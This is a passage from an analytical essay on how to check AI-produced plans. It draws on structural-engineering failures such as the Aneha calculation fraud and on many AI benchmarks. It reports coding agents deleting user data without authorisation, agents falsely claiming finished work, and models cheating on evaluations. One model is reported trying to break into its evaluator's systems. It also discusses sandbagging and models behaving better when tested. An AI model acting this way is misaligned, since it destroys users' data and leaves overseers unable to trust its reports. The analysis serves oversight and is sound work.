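A more dangerous kind of departure is an action that the user never authorised. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four agent products harmless requests in settings that contained a trap. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and the only copy of some important passwords. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted everything in the folder. Qu and colleagues also cite real accidents. An agent from the company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and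 in 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the main database and backup of a company called PocketOS.

Across about 7,500 runs, three of the products took unauthorised actions in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The fourth, OpenHands, asks before continuing, and its rate was between 0.2 and 4.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent, depending on the product. Asking for permission therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model. *SNARE* (2026) reports 19.51 per cent over 10,000 runs, but it adapts its scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary work.

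In one set of paired tests, Claude Code took no unauthorised actions when the request stated what the user had agreed to, but took them in 17.1 per cent of runs when Qu and colleagues removed that passage. They treat this mainly as a problem for measurement, because an agent that obeys a written limit has not shown that it can infer one. The result is encouraging for someone approving a plan, but only for the limits that person thought to write down. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) also found that many agents could drift from their goals under pressure from the material that builds up during a long task, although most did extremely well in short tests. Good behaviour early in a task is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave hours later.

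The approver also cannot rely on the agent's own account of what it did. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents to a written requirement, and none came close to meeting it. Common failures included code that looked complete but did little when it ran, and unsupported claims of completion. The owner of the Hyatt similarly could not rely on G.C.E.'s report on the walkways.

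### Comparing the work with the approved version

Software developers have started to build tools that detect such departures automatically. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes how a program drifts from its specification, the document that sets out what it should do. A developer changes the code and puts off updating the specification. The tests still pass because they test the code, and the next agent follows a specification that no longer matches the code. Agents make the drift worse because they can write several hundred lines a minute.

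The tool in *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) compares the code with the specification each time someone saves a change to the project. It checks, for example, whether each part of the program uses only the parts it has declared, and whether test results support a claim that a piece of work is done. If the code and specification don't match, the tool blocks the change. It uses no AI model, so that the same code always gets the same result and no agent can get a change through by arguing for it. *CodeSpec* (2026) turns the design into tests that run during the work, because agents may gradually overlook a written design over a long task. Some tests check that the planned parts connect as intended, and others check how the program behaves at points along the way.

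Blocking is an advantage over the review at G.C.E., where the technician could only ask a question and accept the answer. But the Spec Growth Engine's developers tested it on small tasks, and such a tool can only check what the specification describes. If the hospital's plan did not mention the old records, the tool would let the agent delete them. Work can also match a specification that is itself wrong. The Hyatt's original joint would have been too weak even if Havens had followed the drawing exactly.

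The agent must also be unable to edit the approved version. Agents using the Spec Growth Engine can help write the specification as well as the code. An agent that is allowed to edit both can make them agree by changing the specification, and the comparison will then show no difference. A hospital could avoid this by locking a copy of the plan it approved and comparing all later work with that copy.

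Comparing each version only with the one before it would miss the combined effect of many small changes. Suppose a fabricator makes ten changes to a joint, each of which reduces its capacity by 3 per cent, and the rules require a new check only when a change reduces capacity by more than 5 per cent. None of the changes would trigger a check, but the joint would end up with 74 per cent of the capacity that the checker approved.

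## Can a check catch a designer who hides the flaw?

The engineers at Sleipner A, Miami and Kansas City made serious mistakes, but none of them meant to design a weak structure. Most checking assumes honest errors like these, which occur regardless of where the checker will look.

Suppose a large structure has five errors scattered at random among its members, and a checker recalculates a fifth of the members. The chance of missing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the checker has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a designer who wants to hide the errors and knows which members the checker will pick can put all five in the other members. The checker then has no chance of finding any, however skilled.

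Drawing the sample at random, after the designer has handed over the design, restores the 67 per cent chance of detection. But engineers usually start with the most heavily loaded members, as a sensible reviewer in Miami would have done, and a designer can predict that choice. Checkers can compromise by choosing most of the sample by judgement and the rest at random. If a checker examines 20 of 100 members, 15 chosen by judgement and five at random, a designer who hides five weak members outside the predictable 15 still has a 27 per cent chance of being caught.

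Honest errors also tend to leave inconsistencies in the documents. A designer who miscopies a load onto page 40 will usually have the right figure on page 12, and a checker can compare the two, but someone hiding the error can change both pages so that they match.

### Aneha's falsified calculations

In November 2005 Japan's land ministry announced that Hidetsugu Aneha, an architect who did structural calculations for other design firms, had falsified the earthquake calculations for a number of buildings, mostly blocks of flats. Officials investigated all 205 buildings he had worked on. According to the ministry's *Status of Investigations into Buildings Linked to Aneha*, by the end of August 2006 they had found falsified calculations for 99 and none for 90. Another firm had made a mistake in the calculations for one building, and the remaining 15 had been cancelled or could not be traced.

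Many of the buildings were far weaker than the law required. Japanese engineers measure this by comparing the sideways force a building can resist with the force the law requires. The ministry's *List of Aneha Buildings Approved by eHomes* (2005) gives estimates for buildings that eHomes, a private checking company, had passed. Of the first 12, one had 78 per cent of the required strength and the rest had between 26 and 56 per cent. The authorities treated anything below 50 per cent as at risk of collapse in an earthquake well short of the strongest on Japan's scale. They banned the use of 11 blocks of owner-occupied flats and two rented blocks.

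Aneha specified steel bars that were too thin and too few, and blamed pressure from builders to cut costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Architect Jolts Trust in Japan Quake Safety*. Investigators concluded that he had acted alone from the start. Makino (2010) explains in *Earthquake Fraud and the Revision of the Architects Act* that Aneha's designs became popular because they were cheap to build and had few columns or walls in the way. In December 2006 a court sentenced him to five years in prison and fined him 1.8 million yen.

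Client pressure can't explain every case. The ministry appointed a committee of engineers, lawyers, journalists and residents' representatives to investigate. Its *Report of the Emergency Committee on Falsified Structural Calculations* (2006) describes other designers whose calculations officials found to be false. One of them had made the figures fit without the client's involvement.

### Why the checkers passed them

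Before construction, a local official or a licensed private company had to confirm that each design complied with the building law. A government advisory council's *Interim Report on Building Safety Administration* (2006) explains that these checks looked for design mistakes and did not allow for malice. In the falsified cases, someone had altered the printed results or figures partway through the calculation, or used an unsuitable method of analysis. A checker who had 21 days to approve the whole building and assumed the pages belonged together could easily miss these problems.

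The calculations for a ten-storey building could run to 300 pages. An official at one checking company told The Japan Times that checking them all was impossible, and an eHomes official called the falsification "skillful" (*Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation*). The government had also certified 106 calculation programs. According to the committee, people came to believe that anything a certified program printed must comply with the law, so checkers rarely examined the model behind it.

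Checkers could have done better even within those limits. After the scandal broke, inspectors found that some checkers had not looked for abnormal values, compared the calculations with the drawings, or checked whether the software had printed error messages. In The Japan Times' *Aneha seen as just part of problem* (2006), the architect Haruyasu Kawaguchi recalls visiting one of the unfinished blocks, where the columns had the same amount of reinforcement from the second floor to the tenth, and less than normal. Lower columns hold up more floors and usually need more steel, so an overview check could have raised suspicion.

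But Kawaguchi knew that Aneha was a cheat, which may have helped as much as skill did. Before the scandal, some buyers had hired architects to check their flats, and those architects missed the falsification. The committee thought they missed it because nobody at the time would have imagined it.

The fraud got past local authorities as well as the private companies, which had entered the market after a change in the law in 1998 and competed on speed and price. When the advisory council reported, officials knew of 100 falsified buildings, including three by other designers. Six private companies had passed 56 of them, and 29 local authorities had passed the other 44. Private companies were by then handling about 56 per cent of all approvals, but their share had been lower in the early years of the fraud, so they may have done somewhat worse than the authorities. All six of the eHomes inspectors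 who passed the 12 buildings had previously worked for local authorities.

### How the fraud came out

None of these checks exposed Aneha. *Incidence of Strict Quality Standards* (Kawaguchi, Murao and Kambayashi, 2013) reports that an architect who happened to come across one of the projects blew the whistle. eHomes then audited its own files and found the falsification on 20 October 2005, according to *The Shock of Japan's Forged Structural Calculations* (Jeong, 2005). Aneha confirmed it at a meeting five days later. The president of eHomes emailed the ministry the next day, but the officials responsible were slow to see how serious the warning was. The minister did not hear about the fraud until a week after they had confirmed it.

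Around April 2004, someone had already raised doubts with Nihon ERI, another private checking company, about a set of structural calculations. The company treated the problem as a mistake in a single application and did not report it to the government. On 22 June 2004, eHomes approved the weakest of the 12 buildings on its list, the one with 26 per cent of the required strength.

Nihon ERI's response would have been reasonable if the error had been honest, since an honest error in one building gives little reason to suspect the designer's other buildings. But evidence that a designer has falsified one calculation is a reason to doubt all of that designer's work. A checker who finds a figure that can't have come from the stated calculation should therefore have it corrected and also report it to whoever approves the designer's other work.

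### The second check of 2007

Since 20 June 2007, many larger buildings in Japan have needed a second structural check by experts working for the prefecture or a body it designates. The ministry's *Current State of the Structural Calculation Review System* gives concrete buildings over 20 metres high as an example. Some smaller buildings also need the check, such as those with widely spaced columns or few walls to resist earthquakes.

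Designers now have to submit their original data so that the checkers can reproduce the results. If the designer used a certified program, the second checker enters the data and runs the calculation again. The designer can no longer hide a flaw by altering the printed output, because the new results won't match it. But the second run will repeat any omission in the data, so the checkers also have to judge whether the data describe the building accurately.

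The new system started badly. The legal time limit for approval rose from 21 days to 35, or up to 70 in some cases, and checkers could now let designers correct only minor faults in their documents. The Financial Express' *Japan's economy licks self-inflicted wounds* reports that housing starts in August and September 2007 were more than 40 per cent lower than a year earlier. The government cut its growth forecast for the fiscal year from 2.1 to 1.3 per cent, and analysts named the housing slump as one of the main reasons.

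Much of this came from how the government introduced the rules. Sumi (2007), in *Revised Building Standard Law and the Present Conditions of the Correspondence*, found no essential technical change in the law and blamed the confusion on poor publicity. There were also too few checkers. In *Current State and Outlook of Each Department*, GBRC, one of the new checking bodies, describes struggling to recruit them before the start date. Forecasts had put the number of checks as high as 70,000 a year, but the actual number was fewer than 20,000.

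The average time to approve a building that needed the second check then fell from about 98 days to about 50 by late 2010, before gradually rising again, according to the ministry's *Trends in Total Review Time*. These figures include time spent on preliminary discussions and the designer's own work.

Other costs lasted longer. Kawaguchi and colleagues estimate that the reform raised the pay of certified architects in Tokyo by 30 per cent without increasing their hours, because the country could not quickly train more. The price of used flats around Tokyo rose by 15 per cent relative to detached houses, partly because buyers expected fewer new flats. Both estimates cover the whole reform, so the second check alone probably cost less. The structural engineers' association JSCA also objected, in *The Situation One Year after the Revision of the Building Standards Act* (2008), that some checkers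 used their new powers to ask excessive questions and demand unnecessary work.

### What the second check catches

Fifteen years later, the second checkers were still asking for more explanation or analysis in many applications. The Japan Conference of Building Administration's *Examples of Issues Raised in Structural Calculation Reviews* (2022) lists the common problems. The most frequent include calculations that disagree with the drawings, computer models that don't match the planned building, and missing calculations for parts the main program doesn't cover, or for the loads from equipment such as rooftop water tanks.

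The list shows that the check finds many ordinary faults. It doesn't show what share of those faults the check finds, and it has no category for fraud. Even a count of frauds caught would be hard to interpret, because a check that deterred all fraud would have none to catch.

Japan also rechecks a sample of calculations after approval. NILIM's *Compliance with building standards (technical assistance in responding to noncompliance cases)* describes how the government research institute helped to recalculate designs for 103 buildings approved by private companies and 389 flats and other buildings across the country. The institute now helps to run such surveys regularly. They work well against a repeat offender. If the government had fully rechecked one building in 50, chosen at random, it would have had an 86 per cent chance of picking at least one of Aneha's 99 buildings, and an even chance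 of picking one by his 35th. Rechecking requires the authorities to keep the documents. Officials took months to investigate Aneha's buildings partly because some local authorities had thrown the applications away.

### Do AI systems misreport their work?

AI models sometimes cheat on tests, and the people running the tests don't always notice. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations. A set-up mistake had made one cyber-security test impossible to pass. During that test, a model tried so persistently to get into the institute's own systems that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

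AISI estimated how much the monitor misses by running it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, much as a researcher might test a design checker by planting errors. The examples include only cheating that people managed to spot, so the monitor may do worse on subtler cases. AISI treats its counts as lower limits.

The evidence for deliberate concealment is more limited. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's December 2025 report, explains that models could deliberately do worse on a test when prompted to, but that AISI had not yet found any that tried to do so spontaneously. Coding agents that claim to have finished work they haven't done mislead anyone who relies on the claim, but they may be making a mistake rather than hiding one.

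A model that detects a test could also behave better in it than in ordinary use. Good behaviour in the test would then be weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Structural engineers don't have this problem with load tests, because a beam's strength doesn't depend on whether someone is testing it.

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed 25 experts about how AI systems might become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. Monitoring and investigation matter more if a model can tell when it is being audited.

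Outside reviewers have started to examine developers' own claims about these risks. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by the American developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version. METR reviewed the February and March versions of the report and promised to update its review if changes in the public version materially affected its opinions. Readers can therefore tell which text METR judged.

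*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that, in its 186-page risk report of August 2026, Anthropic most formally modeled the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings, in which an AI model acts against its developer's intentions where the harm could be great. An outside reader can follow the reasoning in such a report, but a reviewer with only the public documents is like a Japanese checker with only the printed results.

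### Are most flaws ordinary mistakes?

Most flaws in AI-written plans are probably ordinary mistakes, such as a missing load or a misunderstood instruction, and an approver who looks only for deception will miss them. The Japanese surveys support this for buildings. NILIM reports errors in about 24 per cent of the 103 buildings and 13 per cent of the 389 that still had enough earthquake resistance. Most of the errors came from models that did not match the actual building. Only about 1 per cent of the buildings were judged not to be earthquake resistant, even though the surveys concentrated on relatively demanding designs.

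Falsification was much rarer but much more dangerous. By March 2006 officials had assessed 88 of the buildings involved in the scandal, nearly all of them falsified, and 75 fell below the legal minimum. This is not surprising, because a designer has little reason to fake a result that already passes. Similarly, if an AI agent reports that a test passed when it never ran the test, the approver should examine that part of the work closely, whatever caused the false report.

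Some checks catch a flaw whether it is an honest mistake or deliberately hidden. A checker who calculates the loads from the client's brief will find a missing tank whether the designer forgot it or left it out to save money. Rerunning a test will expose a false pass whether the agent lied or misread the output. The checker doesn't have to work out what the designer intended in either case. Asking the designer to explain a strange result is much less reliable, because it works well only if the designer is honest and understands the problem.

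Random samples also work against both, as long as the designer can't predict or influence the choice. After an AI agent has moved a hospital's records, staff could draw 150 at random and compare them with the originals. If 2 per cent of the records are wrong, the staff have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, wherever the errors are. They need originals that the agent could not have altered.

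Warnings about AI systems need to spread more widely than the one about Aneha did, because he worked on 205 buildings and a single AI model can write plans for thousands of organisations. If one hospital finds that a model's plans list checks the model never ran, every other organisation relying on that model has a reason to recheck its own plans.

A random sample is unlikely to catch a single disastrous flaw. If just one of 10,000 records is wrong, a sample of 150 has a 1.5 per cent chance of including it. The approver therefore has to identify the parts of a plan where one flaw could do serious harm, such as the joint that holds up a bridge or the only backup of a hospital's records, and check every one of them.

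## How good are AI systems at structural design, and how are engineers told to check them?

By late 2026, AI systems could usually analyse a small, clearly described frame correctly. But when they adapted real construction drawings to new dimensions, even the best got about half the new values wrong. Someone checking an AI-written design therefore needs to know which tasks these systems do well and which they don't.

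### Analysing a frame

A language model predicts text, so it is not a dependable calculator. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) describes a test of Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, on eight beam problems. The model showed a general understanding of the mechanics, but it did not consistently get the same problem right and did poorly when the loads and supports changed. It did much better when it wrote code describing the beam and left the calculation to an analysis program.

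Later systems use the same method on larger structures. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (April 2026) reported accuracy above 90 per cent on each of 20 frame problems. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (June 2026) reported average accuracy of 90 per cent on ten three-dimensional frames.

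Real buildings are much bigger. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a realistic structural model can take hundreds or thousands of steps to build, and that errors accumulate. If an AI system got each step right 99.9 per cent of the time and nothing caught its mistakes, it would build a 20-step model correctly 98 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-step model only 37 per cent of the time.

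In *StructureClaw* (July 2026), Qin, Gu and colleagues tested nine language models on 50 standard analysis tasks, three times each. To pass, a system had to build a structural model with the right geometry, supports and loads, run the analysis and match the reference results. With only general instructions, the systems produced a structural model in 87 per cent of attempts, but it matched the intended structure in only 25 per cent, and 22 per cent passed every test. Checking only that a model existed would have missed most of the failures.

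The pass rate rose to 82.9 per cent when the systems also had both guidance for each type of structure and stricter validation. Qin and colleagues changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which helped. The best model, GLM-5.2, passed 97.3 per cent of the time and the worst, MiniMax-M3, 50 per cent. A single success was weak evidence of reliability, because on average a model passed all three attempts at only 67 per cent of the tasks.

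The systems did worse when they worked from images or drawing files. They identified the type of structure about 80 per cent of the time but built the right model only 54 per cent.

In another 50 tasks, the request was incomplete, contradictory or impossible. The systems asked for clarification in about 96 per cent of the cases that called for it. Such a system would probably notice if the brief for the two-storey office gave no floor loads. It would be less likely to notice if the brief left out a water tank, because the list of loads would still look complete.

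Typical mistakes include errors of reasoning as well as arithmetic. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (June 2026) sorted the errors that models made in several engineering subjects. In mechanics of materials, the most common was misusing a stress formula. Models also misread the geometry and incorrectly set up free-body diagrams, which isolate one part of a structure and show every force on it. Analysis software will not catch such mistakes, because it calculates whatever structural model it is given.

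### Designing to a code

An AI system can also choose member sizes and have separate software test them. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built in August 2026. The language model proposes a design, a finite element program analyses it, and a code checker compares the results with limits, such as those on stress and sagging. If a beam sags 21 per cent more than the limit, for example, the checker sends the model that figure and an instruction to use a deeper section or a stronger material. The model can revise the design up to ten times.

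Luo and colleagues tried this on 44 beams, trusses and frames. The share of designs that met the code rose from 56.8 per cent without the feedback to 98.6 per cent with it. Changing the language model made no detectable difference, so they credit the outside software with the improvement.

The high pass rate is less impressive than it looks, because the system keeps revising each design until the code checker finds no more violations. The result shows that a language model can use precise feedback, but not whether the designs have flaws that the code checker doesn't test for. The system also used about 5.8 per cent less material, which is normally a benefit. But if the software overestimated strength, as the Norwegian concrete code did for Sleipner A, the system could remove material that the structure needed.

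Luo and colleagues added a step before the analysis in which the user must confirm a picture of the structure showing its dimensions, supports and loads. A user who remembers the roof tank could notice that it is missing from the picture, whereas the code checker would not flag the omission.

### Revising the drawings

The most demanding test of AI models on drawings is *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), which gave seven models tasks based on real bridge and tunnel drawings. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, correctly answered between 93 and 95 per cent of the questions about what the drawings showed. In another task, the models had to produce a new sheet from an existing one and a changed dimension, such as a slab widened from 325 to 350 centimetres. GPT-6 Astra got 48 per cent of the changed values right, and GPT-6.1 Sol got 49 per cent.

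Both models removed more than 80 per cent of the values that needed replacing, so they mostly identified what the change affected but miscalculated the new values. They would have scored higher overall on the test if they had returned the old sheet unchanged.

One task involved the cap of an abutment, the support at the end of a bridge, and lengthened one type of reinforcing bar from 3,430 to 5,042 millimetres. In the real design, the cap had also become wider and skewed, which changed the other bars. GPT-6 Astra kept the cap rectangular. It made one type of bar 810 millimetres too short and left another at its old length, so all the totals were wrong. A checker reviewing such a sheet should start with the values that depend on the changed dimension, including those the AI system did not change.

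Zheng and colleagues used only 19 of these design tasks, and they scored the answers against the original designer's drawings without checking whether the structures would stand up. Some of the wrong values might only have led a builder to order too much steel. But the test is closer to practice than *DrafterBench* (Li and Dong, 2025), which has 1,920 drawing-revision tasks and grades the commands a model gives, not the finished drawing.

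The models also did less work on each sheet when they had more sheets. They took only 1.2 to 2.5 times as many steps to redraw a set of 5 to 14 sheets as to redraw a single sheet. The two GPT-6 models lost 3 to 5 points out of 100 on each sheet, and most of the others lost more than 20.

AI systems also struggle to work across several programs. *EngiWorld* (September 2026) contains 1,301 tasks in 26 professional programs. The best of seven models scored 44.7 out of 100. On tasks that needed several programs to work together, only 3.6 per cent of attempts succeeded. The tasks include electronics and other fields, so the score isn't specific to structures. But structural designers also have to keep their analysis and drawings consistent, and mismatches between the two are among the most common faults that Japan's second checkers find.

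### AI as the checker

Researchers have also tested AI systems on finding errors that other people planted. In March 2026, Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues (2026), in *AEC-Bench*, had experts alter real construction documents and asked four models to find the defects. They ran each model with and without extra tools for reading drawings. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
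|---|---|---|
| Find sheets that don't match the drawing index | 71 | 98 |
| Find references to details that don't exist | 61 | 84 |
| Find titles that don't match what is drawn | 40 | 87 |
| Find conflicts between drawings and specifications | 26 | 72 |
| Find labels that describe the wrong element | 0 | 43 |
| Review a contractor's submittals | 7 | 23 |

In the label task, errors were hard to find when the models had to follow a line from a label to the part it pointed to. The average score on these was 5 per cent, whereas every model found the errors that were clear from the text alone.

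The models raised many false alarms on submittals, the documents a contractor sends for approval, which typically include shop drawings. That is discouraging because a fabricator's dangerous change can appear in submittals, as it did at the Hyatt Regency.

The scores are rough because each model tried each task only once and some tasks had just 14 examples. Three of the four authors worked for the company that makes the extra tools, though those tools lowered some of the scores. The scores for following lines on a drawing are probably out of date, because by November GPT-6 Astra was answering more than 90 per cent of Zheng and colleagues' questions, which depend on matching printed values to the right objects. But answering those questions differs from checking a design, because a checker has to find problems without being told what to look for.

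*AECV-Bench* (January 2026) likewise found that models read the text on drawings well but often miscounted doors and windows, which are mostly drawn as symbols. It recommends using AI to flag likely conflicts and having a person review them before sign-off.

None of these planted errors was in a calculation of strength. The closest comparison is from medicine. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (November 2026) planted faults in records of what AI agents had done for patients. A program with fixed rules caught 71 per cent of the faults, a majority vote of AI judges caught 87 per cent, and the two together caught 97 per cent. If their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have caught about 96 per cent, so they had little tendency to miss the same faults. Pairing two language models usually improves detection much less.

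The original grading program in that study caught 91 per cent of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory test. A checker who looks only at the finished work can easily miss a skipped step. The hospital would miss one in the same way if an agent deleted its old records too early.

### Seattle's trial of automated plan review

Building authorities have begun to try AI on real applications. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes tests on small housing projects between April and August 2025. The CivCheck software reads the documents with AI, then applies fixed rules to what it has read. The city first checks whether an application is complete and then whether the design complies with its codes (Seattle Department of Construction & Inspections, 2026).

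In the first stage, the software examined 29 applications that staff had already screened. The staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejecting them. The software was set up to look for 55 of these and found 48, which is 87 per cent of the 55 and 53 per cent of all 90. It also flagged four land surveys as required when staff had waived them. One of the sites had steep slopes, which normally require a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement.

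For the second stage, the software made 1,262 checks on 57 applications and agreed with the reviewers' final decisions 91.7 per cent of the time. In 6.4 per cent of the checks, about 81, it passed something that a reviewer wanted corrected, and in another 1.9 per cent it flagged something that didn't need correcting.

The 6.4 per cent is a share of all the checks. Because most requirements on a typical application are probably met, the share of errors missed could be much higher. For example, if reviewers had wanted corrections in 200 of the checks, the software would have missed 40 per cent of those.

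The trial also provides little evidence about structural safety. The city classed only two of the 67 types of check as structural, and these covered design criteria and foundation drainage. Its structural reviewers were more sceptical than their colleagues that AI could assess complex engineering. Staff also worried that applicants would treat a pass as proof of compliance, and that reviewers would look only at the items on the list.

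The city recommended a larger trial, limited to checking whether applications are complete. It estimated that the software as tested could cut the median time for that stage from 54.5 days to 29. Starting with completeness checks seems sensible, because a missing form causes delay but doesn't make a building unsafe. Nearby Everett is also expanding a trial of AI in permitting, according to Seattle DJC's *Everett expands AI tech test to speed housing permits*.

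### How well do people find a machine's mistakes?

Seattle's reviewers did their own review before seeing the software's answers. The order matters because of automation bias, undue trust in a machine's answer. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored the instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that warned of problems. Students with the computer noticed 59 per cent of the problems it did not warn about, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same problems.

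Wrong AI answers can mislead professionals too, as they did the radiologists who followed incorrect AI ratings of mammograms. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84 per cent of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those using GPT-4.

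Graders also rated the AI users' recommendations as better written and argued, even when the conclusion was wrong. This is a problem for checkers who use presentation as a clue to errors, because an AI system can present a wrong bar length as neatly as a right one. A junior engineer who doesn't understand a joint, by contrast, will often sketch it hesitantly or ask a question, and reviewers learn to look there first.

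Better AI systems could make the remaining errors harder to find, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Checking a calculation is a different task from searching an image, but engineers could similarly miss more errors after a long run of sound AI-written designs.

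The amount of work could matter even more. Suppose, as in the simple model of checking, that a checker finds half of the remaining errors each hour. With six hours a week, the checker can spend three hours on each of two designs and find 87.5 per cent of their errors. If AI lets the firm produce six designs a week, the checker has one hour for each and finds only half. With four errors in each design, the number missed rises from one a week to 12. Even if the AI-written designs had half as many errors, the checker would miss six a week.

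These experiments did not involve structural engineers, who have calculations to compare and usually more time than laboratory participants. The results therefore can't be used to estimate what share of errors an engineer would miss in an AI-written design, but they suggest that a firm can't assume its usual checking efficiency will hold once AI produces the work.

### What the professional guidance requires

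Professional bodies agree that an engineer who uses AI remains responsible for the design. In an FAQ updated in July 2025, the US National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA) says engineers must validate everything the AI produces and still exercise responsible charge, the American term for personal control over the work they are legally answerable for. It compares an AI system's mistakes to those of interns or junior engineers.

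Comparing AI to an intern makes clear that an engineer can't blame the software, but it is less useful as a guide to checking. A reviewer who knows an intern knows what the intern finds difficult, but may not know where the software is likely to fail. An intern also can't produce 50 designs in a day, as the software might. NCSEA doesn't say how to validate the output, or whether a bridge needs a stricter check than a garden wall.

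The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* is more specific about who should check, suggesting that a senior engineer review any design that AI produces. Firms should also assess the risks of each use, tell clients what they use AI for, and give staff a way to report concerns, anonymously if necessary. When someone reports an unsafe tool, the firm should be able to shut it down and trace other projects where the same error may have gone unnoticed. A rule like this could have helped Nihon ERI in 2004, when it treated a doubtful calculation as a mistake in a single application.

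The British guidance does not set different levels of checking either. The senior engineer who reviews the design could be the person who asked the AI for it, which would make the review closer to a self-check than an independent one. The guidance does suggest not using certain AI tools for hospitals, power stations and major bridges, but the reason is the risk that criminals could steal the plans.

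Of these bodies, only Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations, grades the check by risk. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, from July 2026, sets out three levels:

| Risk | Examples of use | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Formatting text, summarising non-critical information | Basic review |
| Medium | Technical summaries, preliminary analysis | A competent engineer compares the output with known data, calculations or standards |
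| High | Design decisions, safety-critical parts, compliance, formal sign-off | Formal verification, a clear record of sources and assumptions, and independent review |

This is an improvement on a general instruction to check everything, but most structural design falls into the top level, which covers both a small lintel and a suspension bridge. The independent review also only has to follow the firm's "existing quality assurance processes", so in many offices a colleague could do it. Britain's CG 300 specifies much more precisely who must check which structure. It grades the structure rather than the use of AI, so an engineer designing a bridge could follow both.

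The middle level is also riskier than it sounds, because preliminary analysis often determines the design concept, and conceptual mistakes are the hardest for later checkers to see.

The guidance is still developing. CIBSE, the British body for building services engineers, issued its own statement on responsible AI in November 2026, covering the opportunities and the safeguards (Traviss, 2026, *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*).

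### Will junior engineers still learn to check?

A graduate usually starts by designing small beams and joints, makes mistakes, and has a senior engineer explain them. After some years, the graduate can recognise when someone else's beam looks wrong. If AI does the small jobs, firms could run short of people who can check its work.

In *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* (July 2026), Prevatt, a professor at the University of Florida, argues that engineers develop judgement by following a project from the first calculations to the finished structure and living with the consequences. Software and codes had already divided this work into separate tasks, and AI continues the trend. A firm's drawings and reports may look as good as ever while its engineers understand less. Nobody would notice this on a single project, and it might show only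 when something unusual happened.

Prevatt's argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The article draws on informal conversations with senior engineers and on housing in tornado-prone parts of America. After a tornado in 1970, researchers worked out how to make houses more resistant, but builders still repeat the old weaknesses. This failure to apply research began long before AI and has more to do with building codes than with how graduates train. Prevatt also sets no rule for checking AI's work.

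There is some evidence of lost skill in medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who had started to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent before it was introduced. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

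One reply is that engineers faced the same worry with the calculator and then with analysis software. Sleipner A supports both the worry and the reply. Its engineers had come to rely on software to find the critical places in the structure, but the designers of its replacement could still fall back on hand methods because they had learned them.

Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers suggests keeping AI design tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process. NCSEA recommends mentoring and calculation by hand. An experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils, published by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in 2025, gives this approach some support. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later did 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without it than pupils who had practised without a chatbot. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints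 instead of answers did about as well as those who had practised without one.

Juniors may therefore still learn while using AI if they have to work out the answer first. A graduate could size a beam by hand, compare it with the AI system's answer and explain any difference to a senior engineer. This takes longer than accepting the AI system's answer, and a firm competing on price will be tempted to skip it because the resulting shortage of good checkers would not appear for years.

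## Can a checker judge a plan from a more capable designer?

A graduate engineer can catch a more capable AI system's wrong answer by sizing the beam by hand. Whether a checker can also catch errors in harder work depends on what the checker tries to do.

A checker can follow the designer's reasoning and judge each step, or repeat the analysis and compare the results, as CG 300 requires for British bridges. Both take skill close to the designer's. A checker who doesn't understand why the designer chose an unusual joint can't judge the choice, and may not be able to analyse the joint either. But a checker can also ignore the designer's reasoning and test whether the result meets conditions that every sound design must meet. Adding up the forces under the columns is one such test, and it offers some protection against the deference people showed Theodore Cooper at Quebec.

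### Proving that a beam will stand

The lower-bound theorem of plasticity makes such a test conclusive for ductile structures, whose parts can bend or stretch a long way without losing strength. Such a structure will not collapse if anyone can find a set of internal forces that balances the loads and nowhere exceeds the structure's capacity. These don't have to be the forces that actually occur.

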